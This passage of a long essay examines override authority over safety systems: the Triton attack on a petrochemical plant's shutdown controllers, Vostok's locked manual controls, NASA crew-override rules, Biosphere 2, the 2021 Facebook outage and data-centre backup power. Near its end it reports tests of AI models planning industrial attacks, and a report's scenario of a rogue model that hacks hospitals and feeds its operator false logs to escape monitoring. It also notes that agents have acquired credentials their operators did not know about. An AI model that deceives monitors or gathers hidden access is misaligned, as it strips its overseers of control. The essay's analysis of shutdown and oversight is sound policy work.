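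Early in the run, a late stop only uses more of a long runway, so *L* is close to zero and the pilot's better judgement outweighs it. Near V1, a late stop can take the aircraft off the end of the runway, so *L* may be many times *c*. A needless stop also becomes more dangerous at high speed, so there is no fixed answer for the middle of the run.

Sensor quality matters just as much. If half of all alerts were false, the computer's expected loss would be 0.5*c* and the pilot's 0.1*c* + 0.05*L*. A late stop would then have to be eight times as bad as a needless one before the computer should take over. Time pressure alone does not justify letting a computer overrule the pilot, and with MCAS there was no such pressure and the measurement was unreliable.

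Cockpit screens announce an engine failure, and the pilot has to work out what that means at the plane's current speed. Inagaki's analysis suggests that the screens should show "Go" or "Abort" instead if pilots are to keep the decision at all times. But when he and two colleagues tested this in experiments, decisions were less accurate with the improved display alone than when authority passed between pilot and computer.

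Relying on the pilot to ask for help has a similar weakness. Inagaki reviews laboratory studies in which people handled several tasks at once and could hand one of them to a computer. In one study, they performed better when they chose the moment themselves. In another, letting the computer choose worked better when the workload might rise suddenly. Tired people were also less likely to switch the automation on, even when they were supposed to.

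## The Triton attack on a plant's emergency shutdown system

The flight software on the 737 MAX and the A330 acted on false readings that nobody intended, but the Triton attack was deliberate. In 2017, intruders broke into the emergency shutdown system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and installed Triton, malicious software that could have kept the plant running when it needed to stop. The attack is one of the strongest cases for keeping people away from the controls, because the intruders were hostile and far away and the staff seldom needed to alter the shutdown system. Even an operator with full authority to stop the plant would have seen no reason to do so.

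### A separate system for emergencies

A petrochemical plant has an everyday controller that keeps temperatures, pressures and flows near their targets. It also has a **safety instrumented system**, which engineers keep separate so that one fault cannot disable both. If enough of the safety system's devices detect a dangerous condition, it automatically stops the process and brings the plant to a safe state, for example by closing a fuel valve. E&E News, which investigated the attack in 2019, compares the equipment to a household circuit breaker.

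The international standard for these systems, IEC 61511, assigns each safety function a safety integrity level from 1 to 4. A level 1 function must fail less than once in every ten times the plant needs it. Each higher level divides that limit by ten, so level 4 allows fewer than one failure in 10,000. Derbyshire (2016) explains in *The long awaited IEC 61511 edition 2* that the second edition advises designers on how to avoid needing level 4, and that it lets them claim no more than a tenfold reduction in risk from the everyday controller unless that controller also meets the standard.

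Suppose pressure would rise dangerously once a year if nothing corrected it. If the everyday controller cuts that tenfold, to once in ten years, a level 3 safety function then reduces accidents to fewer than one in 10,000 years. Multiplying the two reductions assumes that the systems fail independently, but an intruder who controls both can raise the pressure and disable the shutdown at the same time. The level measures how well a function copes with faults and gives little indication of how well it resists sabotage.

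### Two unexplained shutdowns

US officials did not name the plant. Hart Energy reported that the British government said it was in Saudi Arabia, and E&E News identified it as Petro Rabigh, a refinery and chemical complex on the Red Sea.

According to *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022), from the US research organisation MITRE, the intruders had been on the company's office network for at least a year before they got into the safety system. They moved from the office network to the plant's own network, and then to its Triconex safety controllers, made by Schneider Electric.

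One Saturday in June 2017, a safety controller shut down part of the plant for no apparent reason. Schneider's specialists tested the unit on site and in their laboratory and found nothing very unusual. The plant restarted. On the evening of Friday 4 August, two of the shutdown systems tripped. Control room staff again saw nothing wrong, but this time engineers searched more widely and found unexpected traffic between networks that should have been isolated. Investigators then found Triton on at least six controllers. The plant stayed shut for more than a week, and at first nobody could rule out an insider.

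The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), a notice to companies, attributes the August shutdown to bugs in Triton. The bugs caused an anomaly, and the safety controllers responded by putting the plant into a safe state. The intruders probably did not want a shutdown. People close to the investigation told E&E News that the intruders had meant to keep their access and wait.

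The plant was lucky, but its designers also deserve credit for making the controllers stop the process when something was wrong with the controllers themselves. In June the staff had apparently taken such a stop for a false alarm, since the process was running normally. Their mistake gave the intruders about two more months. An unexplained stop may be the only sign of tampering with a safety system, and people who treat it as a nuisance will miss the tampering.

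Triton could do little harm while the plant ran normally. The danger was that the safety system would fail to shut the plant down in an emergency. Julian Gutmanis, who led the first investigation, listed the release of toxic hydrogen sulphide and explosions among the possible results. Investigators took the intruders' access to the safety system as a sign that they had also breached the everyday controls, so they may have been able to cause an emergency themselves.

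According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, the conspirators designed Triton to make the plant run unsafely while appearing normal. The operators would have had an override, but even a watchful operator might not have known to use it.

### Six keys in the wrong position

Each safety controller had a key switch on the front. Engineers could reprogram the controller from a workstation when the switch was set to "program", a Schneider expert explained in Fox Business' *Hack at Saudi Petrochemical Plant Compromised a Safety Shut-Off System*. Schneider advised customers not to leave it there. Triton could install itself only when the switch was in that position, according to ICS-CERT's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)*, an advisory from the US government's industrial security team.

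According to Darknet Diaries, a podcast about hacking, the walk from the control room to the controllers takes ten minutes, and operators left the key where it was because they were lazy. Laziness is a guess, but the walk matters either way. Engineers who make several changes in a week can save hours by leaving the key where it is, and on most days nothing bad happens. The switch was an interlock that worked only if people put up with the walk, and they never saw the benefit of doing so.

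After the attack, government agencies suggested ways to make a forgotten key harder to overlook. ICS-CERT recommended locked cabinets and an alarm on the operators' screens whenever the switch is in the programming position. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security added that staff should remove the key and secure it, and the FBI told owners to audit their keys regularly. The alarm seems the best trade-off because it doesn't restrict authorised engineers' access. It will work less well at a plant where engineers reprogram so often that everyone gets used to seeing it.

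Schneider released a corrected version of the controller in June 2018. Nearly four years later, the FBI warned that older, vulnerable versions were still in use. Owners of these older versions can turn a key today, but they may have to wait until the plant next shuts down to upgrade.

### Attribution and charges

In October 2018 the security firm FireEye connected the attack with TsNIIKhM, a Russian state research institute in Moscow. FireEye had high confidence in the connection but acknowledged that it had no specific evidence that the institute built Triton. Suspicion could easily have fallen on Iran, because a group that analysts link to its government had also probed the targeted company's networks.

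The US government sanctioned the institute in October 2020, and the U.S. Treasury Department's *Treasury Targets Sanctions Evasion Networks and Russian Technology Companies Enabling Putin’s War* (2022) states that the institute developed Triton. In March 2022 prosecutors unsealed an indictment of Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer there. He faces two counts that each carry up to 20 years in prison and one that carries up to five. A week later the Treasury Department sanctioned him and two of the institute's leaders.

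The indictment also alleges that in 2018 the conspirators studied similar refineries in the United States and tried and failed to break into the computers of the company that owned them. The U.S. Department of Justice notes that an indictment is only an allegation. The motive is unclear. Russia and Saudi Arabia were on good terms in 2017, and some observers suggested to E&E News that the attackers may have used the plant to practise.

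A second indictment unsealed the same day accuses three Russian intelligence officers of a campaign against energy companies that reached the business network of the Wolf Creek nuclear plant in Kansas. The computers on that network had no direct connection to the equipment that runs the plant, a separation that can keep intruders from reaching that equipment.

### Turning protection off for good reasons

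Plants cannot harden a safety system by sealing it against all interference, because technicians have to repair and test it. A safety function may go unused for years, and a dead sensor or stuck valve can go unnoticed all that time. To test a high-pressure trip on a running plant, a technician feeds it a false high reading, which would shut the plant down unless someone had blocked the trip first. Some trips also have to be blocked during start-up. For example, a trip that stops a pump when the flow is too low would keep it from starting, because the flow is zero until the pump runs.

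A **bypass** is an override of the safety system that temporarily prevents a safety function from acting, while operators still see its measurements and alarms. Instrumentation Tools, a training site for engineers, sets out the clauses of IEC 61511 that limit bypasses.

| Limit | What the standard asks for | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A maximum duration, set in advance | A temporary bypass becomes permanent |
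| Authorisation | Approval for every bypass, and a key lock or password to prevent unauthorised ones | Anyone at the console can remove the protection |
| Display | A visible indication, with alarms still working | The next shift believes that the protection is on |
| Record | An entry in a bypass log | Nobody notices that the same function is off every week |

The plant may keep running during a bypass only if a hazard analysis has shown that other measures reduce the risk enough. These measures might include a second sensor or a person watching a gauge beside the stop button.

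The time limit matters more than it may seem. If emergencies are equally likely at any hour, a function that fails on one demand in 1,000 is as dangerous as a perfect one that is switched off for just under nine hours a year. Forgetting to remove a bypass over a two-day weekend uses up more than five years of a level 3 function's allowance. A bypass during start-up is riskier still, because conditions change quickly and emergencies are more likely than usual.

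The standard also says that a bypass should not disable manual shutdown. Unless the plant's safety specification states otherwise, operators must have a manual control, such as an emergency stop button, that works the shutdown valves independently of the safety system's computer. Such a button would still have worked at the Saudi plant with Triton on the controllers, but someone would have needed a reason to press it. Jeffries and colleagues recommend other protections less exposed to malicious software, including pressure relief valves and relay-based shutdown logic.

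Britain's safety regulator, HSE, uses IEC 61511 to judge how these systems are maintained and modified. Its *Discipline guidance* calls for detailed inspection wherever a safety instrumented system is the only thing reducing a risk. The standard's second edition made a security risk assessment compulsory. Derbyshire noticed that it required owners to identify threats but gave them no direction on what to do about those threats later.

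Leaving a controller's key at "program" is much like bypassing a safety system without documenting it. Anyone on the right network could reprogram the six controllers while the keys stayed there, and no deadline or alarm prompted anybody to turn the keys back.

### Power, water and AI

Attackers have since moved on to other targets. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Lee (2026) reports that a group attacked Polish energy sites in December 2025, including systems that manage renewable power. Lee attributes the attack to the group that hit Ukraine's power grid in 2015 and 2016, and calls it the first major coordinated cyberattack on distributed energy, which comes from many small generators rather than a few large ones. Lee also says another group spent months mapping control loops across US infrastructure.

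Lee heads Dragos, which sells security for industrial systems, so he has a commercial interest in his figures. He reports that organisations that thoroughly monitored their industrial networks contained ransomware in five days on average, compared with 42 across the industry. They may have done better partly because they had more money and staff. But the first investigation at the Saudi plant supports his main point, that people who cannot see what happened inside a controller may mistake an attack for a fault.

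AI may make such attacks easier to prepare. In October 2026 the security company Frenos published tests of how well ten unnamed AI models could plan attacks on industrial systems such as water treatment. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that three of the models produced a working plan in roughly 90% of attempts. Three that the researchers classed as frontier models succeeded in between 17.9% and 31.9% of attempts. Among models that anyone can download, the best foreign one succeeded in 36.2% of attempts and the best American one in 5.2%.

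The models received information about their targets and only had to plan the attacks, so these rates do not measure how often a real attack would succeed. They do suggest that planning an attack, which once took scarce expertise, is becoming easier. Frenos also used a fairly simple set-up, and its co-founder expects better tools to raise the scores.

### What a key can hold back

If the safety controller can be reprogrammed only when someone standing at it turns a key, a remote attacker has to recruit or deceive somebody on site, however capable the attacker's software is. The key also restricts the program that runs the plant's everyday process. While the key is at "run", that program cannot rewrite the limits that trigger a shutdown, and staff do not need to know whether a fault, an intruder or the program's own goals caused the attempt.

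This holds only if the switch physically blocks the change. If the safety controller's software checks the switch's position to determine what to allow, malicious software that got in earlier may be able to bypass that check. The gas system in Idaho had the same weakness when workers relied on a setting at the panel instead of a closed valve.

The drawback of the key is that someone has to be on site to turn it. A refinery has staff within a ten-minute walk, but a wind farm or a pumping station may have nobody there for hours. If a company discovers a flaw in the shutdown logic at a hundred such sites, it must send a person to each one, and the flaw remains until they arrive. The key also does not prevent misuse by the person who holds it.

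Refinery owners can accept those drawbacks because the key slows changes to the shutdown system but not an emergency stop, which doesn't need the key. An unnecessary stop costs money but usually leaves people safe. Power grids and water supplies are harder cases because an attacker may want to cut off the service. Their owners also have to guard the stop button, and each guard could delay an operator who has good reason to press it.

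## Spacecraft and sealed habitats

A spacecraft has to carry its key on board because nobody can be sent to turn it, as they can at a refinery. Before Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space on 12 April 1961, engineers locked the manual controls of his capsule, Vostok 1, and put the unlocking code in an envelope on board. They feared that he would lose his judgement in orbit, but they knew he might need those controls to get home.

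### Gagarin's envelope

Before Gagarin's flight, nobody knew how a human mind would cope with weightlessness. Dogs had come back from orbit in good health, but the cosmonauts had experienced at most 30 seconds of weightlessness at a time on training flights. The Soviet leadership approved the flight on 3 April, according to Siddiqi's *Declassified Sources on Gagarin*. At that meeting, Nikita Khrushchev asked whether the cosmonaut would stay mentally stable and able to work. The chief designer, Sergei Korolev, had to personally assure him, according to Gerovitch's *Human-Machine Issues in the Soviet Space Program*.

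Vostok flew automatically, but in an emergency the cosmonaut could turn the capsule to the correct angle and fire the braking rocket by hand. In an unmanned test in May 1960, the rocket had fired in the wrong direction and pushed the capsule into a higher orbit. A confused cosmonaut could have made the same mistake, so the designers blocked the manual orientation system with a digital lock. But the lock would also keep a sane cosmonaut from correcting the same mistake by the autopilot.

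The designers argued over whether to give Gagarin the code that unlocked the controls or radio it to him if he needed it. Korolev chose to put it in an envelope inside the cockpit, according to *Man and Woman in Space* (1981), a chapter of James Oberg's book *Red Star in Orbit*. He thought the radio was more likely to fail than the autopilot. Gagarin would need the code only if the autopilot failed, and the envelope also let him use it without help when he was far from Soviet territory, on a route that went past the tip of South America and over west Africa.

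The envelope also worked as a crude test of sanity, since a man who could open it, read three digits and enter them was probably not raving. The lock did not protect against a man who was calm but mistaken.

Korolev wanted Gagarin to watch the equipment and touch nothing, while the leading physician, Vladimir Yazdovskii, wanted him to do more. Officials decided that he would check equipment before launch, take notes in a journal and report by radio, partly to keep his mind off any fear. He was to open the envelope containing the code only in an emergency. But according to The Moscow Times (2011), Oleg Ivanovsky, an engineer on the project, whispered the code, 1-2-5, as he walked Gagarin to the capsule. Gagarin smiled and said that his instructor had already told him. *Man and Woman in Space* gives the code as 1-4-5, but it dates from a time when Western writers had little reliable information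 about the programme, so Ivanovsky's recollection is the better evidence.

Two people close to Gagarin had therefore each decided that the lock was a greater danger to him than a possible mental breakdown. Telling him the code saved him the time of opening the envelope and removed the test of his sanity. Gagarin never needed the code, because the automatic system brought him down.

Oberg blames space doctors for the lock. Gerovitch, who had access to diaries and archives, finds that the doctors were not pushing for automation, and traces the automation partly to military needs. Korolev's bureau had won approval for Vostok by presenting it as a spacecraft that could also serve as an unmanned spy satellite, so it had to be fully automatic. The engineers designed the manual controls afterwards. These were meant partly to convince the cosmonaut that he could save himself if everything else failed,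 and a lock he could not open would have defeated that purpose too.

### When the automatic system failed

Cosmonauts on later Vostok flights tested the manual controls successfully, but the engineers took the same flights as proof that the automatic system was reliable. When they refitted the capsule for a two-man crew and a spacewalk, they moved the hand controller and the optical sight from in front of the commander to his left, to make room for other equipment.

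That capsule, Voskhod 2, flew in March 1965. As Pavel Beliaev and Alexei Leonov prepared to come home, the automatic system shut down working orientation engines because an error in its mathematical model led it to treat them as faulty. An interlock then blocked the braking rocket because the capsule was not facing the right way. Mission control ordered the crew to orient the capsule by hand.

Beliaev and Leonov could not work the controls from their seats, so Beliaev took off his helmet and lay across both seats while Leonov held him by the torso to stop him floating in front of the sight. They then had to return to their seats to balance the capsule before firing the rocket, which delayed the firing by 30 to 40 seconds. At orbital speed, a spacecraft travels roughly 230 to 310 kilometres in that time. They landed deep in a forest and spent two nights there before rescuers arrived.

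The designers had made these controls hard to use because they did not expect anyone to need them. In an emergency, this had a similar effect to locking them. The investigating commission criticised the cabin's layout and the crew for breaking rules. It left both criticisms out of its final report, one in exchange for the other, so the crew kept their reputations and the designers avoided a written finding against the layout.

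Soviet cosmonauts had little say in the design of their spacecraft, because the air force trained them but a separate ministry built the spacecraft. They argued that designers should first work out what the person would do and then build the machine around that role. The engineers replied, reasonably, that automation let them test a spacecraft without risking anyone and shortened the crew's training. But a crew trained mainly to repeat fixed steps, as Soviet crews were, is poorly prepared for unforeseen failures, which are the main reason to give it manual controls.

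### What NASA requires today

NASA (2023) is closer to the cosmonauts' position. Its current standard for human-rating, the process of certifying that a spacecraft is safe for people, gives crews broad power to override automation. The exceptions are narrow, but one is important.

| Power | Who has it | Condition or exception |
|---|---|---|
| Override high-level software, including automatic aborts and changes of mode | Crew | Only when the switch to manual control will not cause a catastrophic event |
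| Steer the spacecraft and control which way it points | Crew | Not during the climb through the atmosphere, if limits on stress and heating cancel the benefits of manual control |
| Monitor and operate the spacecraft's systems | Crew | Where this is necessary for the mission, or would prevent a catastrophic event or an abort |
| Monitor and operate the systems remotely | People elsewhere, usually in mission control | The same three conditions |
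| Start an abort during launch | Crew, ground control and the software | The software must start one when it detects an impending catastrophic failure |

A catastrophic event is one that kills or permanently disables someone on board, or destroys a major part of the spacecraft in a way that could do so. The steering exception covers roughly the first 100,000 feet of the climb. During that stretch, a rocket has to follow a very tight path to avoid breaking up, and the crew's only information about that path would come from the guidance computer, so they could only copy what it was doing. The rule also doesn't apply when there is nothing to steer, for example while a capsule descends under parachutes.

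The automatic abort pulls the crew's capsule away from a failing rocket. The standard requires the software to trigger it without asking the crew, but also lists automatic aborts among the things a crew must be able to override. The condition in the first row makes these requirements compatible. If the rocket is about to explode, cancelling the abort would cause a catastrophic event, so the crew has no right to override it. If a faulty sensor has triggered an abort on a healthy rocket and there is time to intervene, the crew can override it.

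The crew may not know which of these is happening. NASA has each programme decide in advance how to apply the rule and document this in its certification plan, rather than leaving the question to the crew in the moment. This is somewhat like the hard envelope limits on an Airbus, because engineers have judged beforehand where human discretion does more harm than good.

Starting an abort is much easier than stopping one, since the software, the crew or the ground can each start one alone. This makes missed aborts rarer and needless ones more common. NASA has reason to accept that tradeoff, because a needless abort loses a mission and a missed one can kill the crew. According to the standard, two Soyuz crews survived catastrophic rocket failures because they had a robust abort system.

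Choosing from a menu of options set by the automatic guidance does not count as manual control. NASA considers the best arrangement to be a separate flight control system that bypasses the failed one. At minimum, the crew must be able to bypass the guidance computer, but their commands may still go through the ordinary flight control system. This minimum would help if the computer had chosen the wrong destination, but not if the system that works the thrusters had a fault.

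The same standard requires a spacecraft to survive at least one accidental action by an operator without a catastrophic event, even if some other part has already failed. NASA also wants a way to limit the damage software can do, because it is very hard to prove that complex software contains nothing dangerous. Designers therefore have to protect crews from a single slip while leaving them their authority, whereas Vostok's lock protected them by taking it away.

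### A dispute over landing on the Moon

NASA now buys landing services from companies that design and own their spacecraft. One of them, SpaceX, is building a version of its Starship to land astronauts on the Moon. NASA and SpaceX disagree on whether it meets the requirement that a crew be able to override the automatic systems during descent, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Examining the Commercial Lander Services Powering NASA's Return to the Moon*, published in May 2026.

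The inspector general's audit two months earlier had warned that the problem was getting worse. If the two sides did not agree before the final design review, the schedule might "lock in automation as the only available landing method" (quoted in SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS*, 2026). SpaceX might then ask for a waiver. The deadline would entrench automation, because adding manual controls late would take too long. Blue Origin, which is building a second lander, had not yet made its key decisions on manual control.

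There are reasonable arguments for a waiver. The lander is 171 feet tall and might tip over on rough ground, and a computer may well land it more precisely than a person could. NASA has already granted SpaceX a waiver for Crew Dragon, the capsule that takes astronauts to the International Space Station. But SpaceX had flown a cargo version of Dragon for years before Dragon carried people, and the lunar lander will have no comparable record. A single successful test landing would be weak evidence of reliability, since even a lander that crashed half the time would have an even chance of passing.

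The inspector general recommended that NASA review the Dragon waiver for lessons, and NASA agreed. The auditors called manual control "part of an essential crew survival strategy", according to ArcaMax. One reason to take that seriously is that, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Artemis Lander Program Faces Schedule Delays and Unmitigated Crew Safety Risks*, NASA could not rescue astronauts stranded in space or on the Moon.

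Boeing's Starliner capsule lost the ability to manoeuvre as it approached the space station on its first flight with a crew, in 2024. The commander flew by hand for part of the approach while controllers on the ground restarted failed thrusters, and the capsule docked safely. NASA still put the flight in its most serious category of mishap because of what might have happened. Manual control helped, but it could not have replaced the thrusters. A crew landing on the Moon would have less time to wait for help from the ground.

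### The doors of Biosphere 2

On a spacecraft, the crew, ground controllers and designers at least want the same thing. At Biosphere 2, a sealed complex of glasshouses near Tucson, Arizona, two groups fought over the doors, and both claimed to be protecting the experiment.

Biosphere 2, a sealed habitat that cost about $150 million and covered a little over three acres, contained a small rainforest, a desert and an ocean with a coral reef. Its builders hoped it could be a prototype for a space colony. The first crew of eight lived inside for two years, recycling their air, water and waste. Their air lost oxygen faster than the plants replaced it, and the level fell from about 21% to about 14% over 16 months before managers pumped more in. The decline was dangerous, but it was slow enough for people to measure it and respond.

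A second crew of seven entered on 6 March 1994. Less than four weeks later Edward Bass, the Texas billionaire who had financed the project, went to court to remove the managers who had conceived and built it. He put an investment banker, Steve Bannon, in charge.

Before dawn on 4 April, two members of the first crew, Abigail Alling and Mark Van Thillo, pulled open five of the doors and broke their seals, The New York Times (2019) recounts. Alling had tended the ocean, and Van Thillo had run most of the life-support equipment. The police also suspected them of smashing half a dozen oxygen valves, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Biosphere Project Air Seals Broken* (1994). The break-in emptied the "lungs", large chambers that balanced the air pressure inside.

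Alling said she had ended the experiment because the new management put the crew and the system at risk, and she denied sabotaging it. A project spokesman said she had sabotaged it and that the experiment was continuing. John Corliss, the science director, called the exchange of air significant but thought it had done little harm to the research, because scientists could measure it. He added that the crew were enthusiastic about carrying on.

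The two sides disagreed about where authority came from. Bass had paid for the habitat and had a federal court order. Alling and Van Thillo had no court order, but they had learned the life-support system by depending on it for two years, and they believed the new managers did not know it. The seven people inside had the most at stake. Corliss said they wanted to stay, but he worked for the side that wanted them to stay.

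Alling's case is weaker because the change of managers put no one in immediate danger, though it may have made a future emergency more likely. Opening the doors would have been enough to let in fresh air, so if she and Van Thillo also smashed valves, that is hard to explain as a safety measure. In their favour, the intervention was unlikely to hurt anyone, because the outside air was breathable and the crew could have walked out at any time, whereas on Mars the same act would have killed all seven.

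The sheriff's office said the pair would face charges of trespass and criminal damage, and would answer for breaching the court order. Police later arrested them. They sued the company that ran Biosphere 2, and in 1996 a jury ordered it to pay them about $600,000. The jury also ordered the pair to pay the company about $40,000 for the damage. The awards did not establish whether the crew had been in danger.

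The second mission ended early, in September 1994. KQED reports that Bannon ran the project for about two years before Columbia University took over and let air flow through the almost airtight building. The building was then no longer a closed system, so nobody had to decide who could open the doors.

### Who controls the air

Charles Cockell, an astrobiologist at the University of Edinburgh, has spent years studying how people might stay free in a settlement on the Moon or Mars. The argument in his book *Interplanetary Liberty* (2022) begins with the fact that people in a space settlement depend on whoever manufactures their air, whereas no government on Earth can ration air.

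Leaving is also hard. A person on Earth who dislikes a town's government can walk to the next town, but a settler would need a spacesuit or a vehicle and somewhere with spare air to go to, and the same authority might control all of these. Whoever runs the air, water and exits could therefore put more pressure on people than most governments on Earth can.

One careless or malicious person could kill many others by damaging a wall or a pump. Inspections, limits on movement and restricted access to machinery would therefore have a sound and permanent justification. A ruler who wanted to silence critics could use the same justification. Cockell's argument also holds without such a ruler, because frightened residents might ask for the restrictions themselves, and each new rule might look reasonable on its own.

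The engineering half of this argument is sound, but the timescale depends on how much space each person has and what fails. A person breathes out roughly a kilogram of carbon dioxide a day. In a habitat with 100 cubic metres of air per person, at the same pressure as on Earth, the gas would build up by about half a percentage point a day if the equipment that removes it stopped. It would reach 4%, where headaches begin, in about a week, or in about 18 hours in a shelter with a tenth of the space. If someone shut off the air supply to a roomy habitat, others would have days to respond to the threat, but a hole in the wall could kill within minutes.

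The political half of Cockell's argument is a prediction that nobody can test yet, because no such settlement exists. Submarines and Antarctic stations also confine people under strict authority and have not generally become tyrannies, but their crews go home after some months to countries with courts. Biosphere 2 gives the prediction only slight support. It shows that people can start fighting over control of a sealed habitat within weeks, but that fight began with money and management on the outside, and the occupants were free to leave.

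His remedies are partly physical. Settlers should divide control of life support among several groups and build more capacity than they need. These two measures depend on each other. If two companies each make half of a settlement's oxygen, either can threaten everybody, so dividing control has only added a second potential tyrant. Three plants that can each meet half the demand are safer, because any one can stop without causing a shortage. That takes 50% more capacity than the settlement uses. With five plants, the spare capacity needed falls to 25%, though two of the five could still cause a shortage if they acted together. None of this helps if all the oxygen runs through one set of pipes and one person controls the valves.

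Cockell also wants people to have the right to leave and the right to dissent. Both need equipment as well as laws. People can use the right to leave only if they have spare suits, vehicles and a berth on a ship home. Dissenters need a way to speak to other residents that the authorities cannot switch off. It also helps if they can read the air sensors themselves, because otherwise they would have to rely on the authorities to tell them whether a safety rule was necessary.

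One objection is that every spare plant has to come from Earth or take up the settlers' labour, and the first outposts will probably have a single system run by a small team. Early settlers could reasonably accept this for a few years, but they might find it hard to divide control later, when one group already held all of it. Another objection is that settlers would also have power over the people in charge, who would breathe the same air and need technicians to keep it clean. A strike by those technicians would be a formidable threat, but it would also endanger people who had no part in the dispute.

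The most serious reply is that a habitat, unlike a city, cannot tolerate even one reckless occupant. In a city, the harm done by a few people who ignore safety rules is usually local. If one resident in 1,000 would tamper with an airlock given the chance, a settlement of 1,000 people would contain one such person on average. A single successful attempt might kill everybody, so no right of dissent can include a right to tamper with an airlock.

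The risk of sabotage is a good reason to restrict particular acts, such as opening a hatch alone or altering a pump, but a much weaker reason to restrict what people say or whom they meet. Requiring two people to open an outer door would stop a lone saboteur and leave everyone free to criticize the rule. Builders can also limit the harm by dividing the habitat into compartments with doors that shut automatically if the pressure drops, but they then have to decide whether people on the leaking side can open those doors.

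## Data centres that are hard to enter and hard to switch off

Few people work inside a data centre, so its owner can lock it more tightly than a space habitat without trapping a crew. On 4 October 2021, locks meant to keep out thieves and saboteurs also delayed Facebook's own engineers, who needed to get in to end an outage the company had caused.

### How Facebook cut itself off

Facebook's data centres exchange traffic over a private fibre-optic network called the backbone. During routine maintenance, somebody issued a command to check how much capacity the backbone had, and the command took down every connection, Facebook (2021) reported the next day. An audit tool should have blocked the command, but a bug let it through. A company spokesman had nothing to add when Communications of the ACM asked about the tool, so outsiders do not know exactly what the command or the bug was.

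An automatic rule then made the outage worse. Facebook's smaller sites run DNS servers, which look up the numerical address behind a web name. These servers advertise their own location to the rest of the internet. They withdraw the advertisement if they cannot reach the data centres, because that usually means the site has a bad connection and other sites can take over its traffic. This time every site lost contact at once and all the servers withdrew their advertisements, so browsers could no longer find Facebook even though the DNS servers still worked. Like the interlock on Fukushima's condensers, the rule suited a local fault but did harm when everything failed at once.

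Engineers could not repair the backbone remotely because the normal network and the out-of-band network, a backup for reaching equipment when the normal one fails, were both down. The loss of DNS had also broken many of the internal tools they would have used to find the fault. DatacenterDynamics' *Facebook blames major outage on maintenance work* reports that employees were locked out of their offices and could not use the company's security log-in, which relied on Facebook's own systems.

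The company sent engineers to the data centres. The buildings are hard to get into, and the routers inside are hard to modify even with physical access, so the engineers lost more time activating the secure access procedures. After restoring the backbone, they brought the load back gradually, because power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts and a sudden return could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. They had practised this in "storm" drills that take a data centre or a whole region offline, but they had never practised losing the backbone. The outage lasted about seven hours.

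Santosh Janardhan, the vice-president of infrastructure, wrote in the account that the company's work to keep out intruders had "slowed us down". He still thought the tradeoff was worthwhile, because the company gets much better security every day, while recovery is slower only after an event that he hoped would be rare.

Facebook did not publish figures to support this, but Janardhan could easily be right. Suppose, for illustration, that the barriers added three hours to an outage that happens once in ten years, an average of 18 minutes a year. They would make up for that lost time if they prevented one day-long shutdown by intruders every 80 years. This calculation gives every lost hour equal weight, which is roughly fair for a social network. It would be a poor guide for a data centre that runs hospital records or ambulance dispatch, where the first hour may matter more than the rest of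 the day.

Janardhan's argument also justifies only part of what went wrong. Guards and tamper-resistant routers delayed staff, but they also slow down intruders. An emergency network that fails along with the main one does not keep intruders out, nor does a log-in that stops working when staff most need it. Facebook could fix both weaknesses without making a break-in easier.

### Power that outlasts the grid

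People who can't get through the doors of a data centre may also be unable to stop it by cutting its electricity from outside, because owners have spent a great deal of money on keeping data centres running through power cuts. When the grid supply fails, batteries typically take over at once and power the servers until diesel generators start. This equipment works the same way whether a storm has brought down the line or an official has ordered the utility to disconnect it.

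In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University report, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) cite two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. They conclude that cutting the grid supply is at best a weak backstop.

How long a site can run on its generators depends on how much fuel it has and how much of the site needs to stay on. If the tanks hold enough diesel to run everything for 48 hours, but the program that officials want to stop needs only a tenth of the servers, the fuel could last up to 20 days once someone or something switches off the rest. The real figure would be lower because generators burn fuel less efficiently at low load. A program might need so few servers because running a finished AI model takes far less computing than training it.

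Some new data centres will have their own power stations. According to New Labor Forum's *Will the Data Center Boom Make the Climate Go Bust?* (2026), Caterpillar is installing four gigawatts of gas generators for a data-centre campus in Utah, which is more power than the city of Austin, Texas, uses. If a campus like that never connects to the grid, a utility can't cut off its power, and officials would have to stop the gas supply or send someone to shut down the plant.

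Engineers could fit the batteries and generators with a remote switch that officials control. Officials could then shut down a data centre much faster, but an intruder who broke into the switch could black out every service in the building. Data centres lose grid power to storms and equipment faults fairly often, whereas no government is known to have cut one off to stop an AI system. An owner who looks only at past losses will therefore choose more backup power and no remote switch. That decision is reasonable for each owner, but it increases the number of sites that nobody outside can turn off.

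### A ladder with six steps

The Brown report, published on 28 October 2026, examines what US officials could do if an AI system escaped its operator's control. It concludes that neither federal nor state officials could legally cut the power quickly. The report lists the possible responses in order of escalation, with cutting the grid supply last because it is the most costly and least precise.

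| Step | Action | Who would take it | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Notice the problem | The developer or the company using the system | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Disconnect it from the network and cancel its credentials | The developer or cloud provider, voluntarily | It holds accounts or access tokens that no human knows about |
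| 3 | Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are already running on machines outside the developer's control |
| 4 | Shut down the site | The data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Compel others to disconnect the site from the network | Internet carriers, exchanges and the owner of the shared site | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are ill-suited or untested |
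| 6 | Cut the grid supply | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system uses computers abroad |

The first two steps already show signs of trouble. Colgan and colleagues note that AI agents may have been able to get around monitoring during tests, and that some have acquired and used credentials their operators didn't know about.

The report's main example is a moderately dangerous system whose location is known. A mid-sized firm licenses a leading model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it in rented space at a shared data centre. Over several weeks, the adapted model breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and begins extracting payments disguised as consulting fees. It gives the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring does not detect the attacks. The original developer has no control over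 the adapted version or the machines it runs on. If the firm and the data centre do not act, officials have to go to court.

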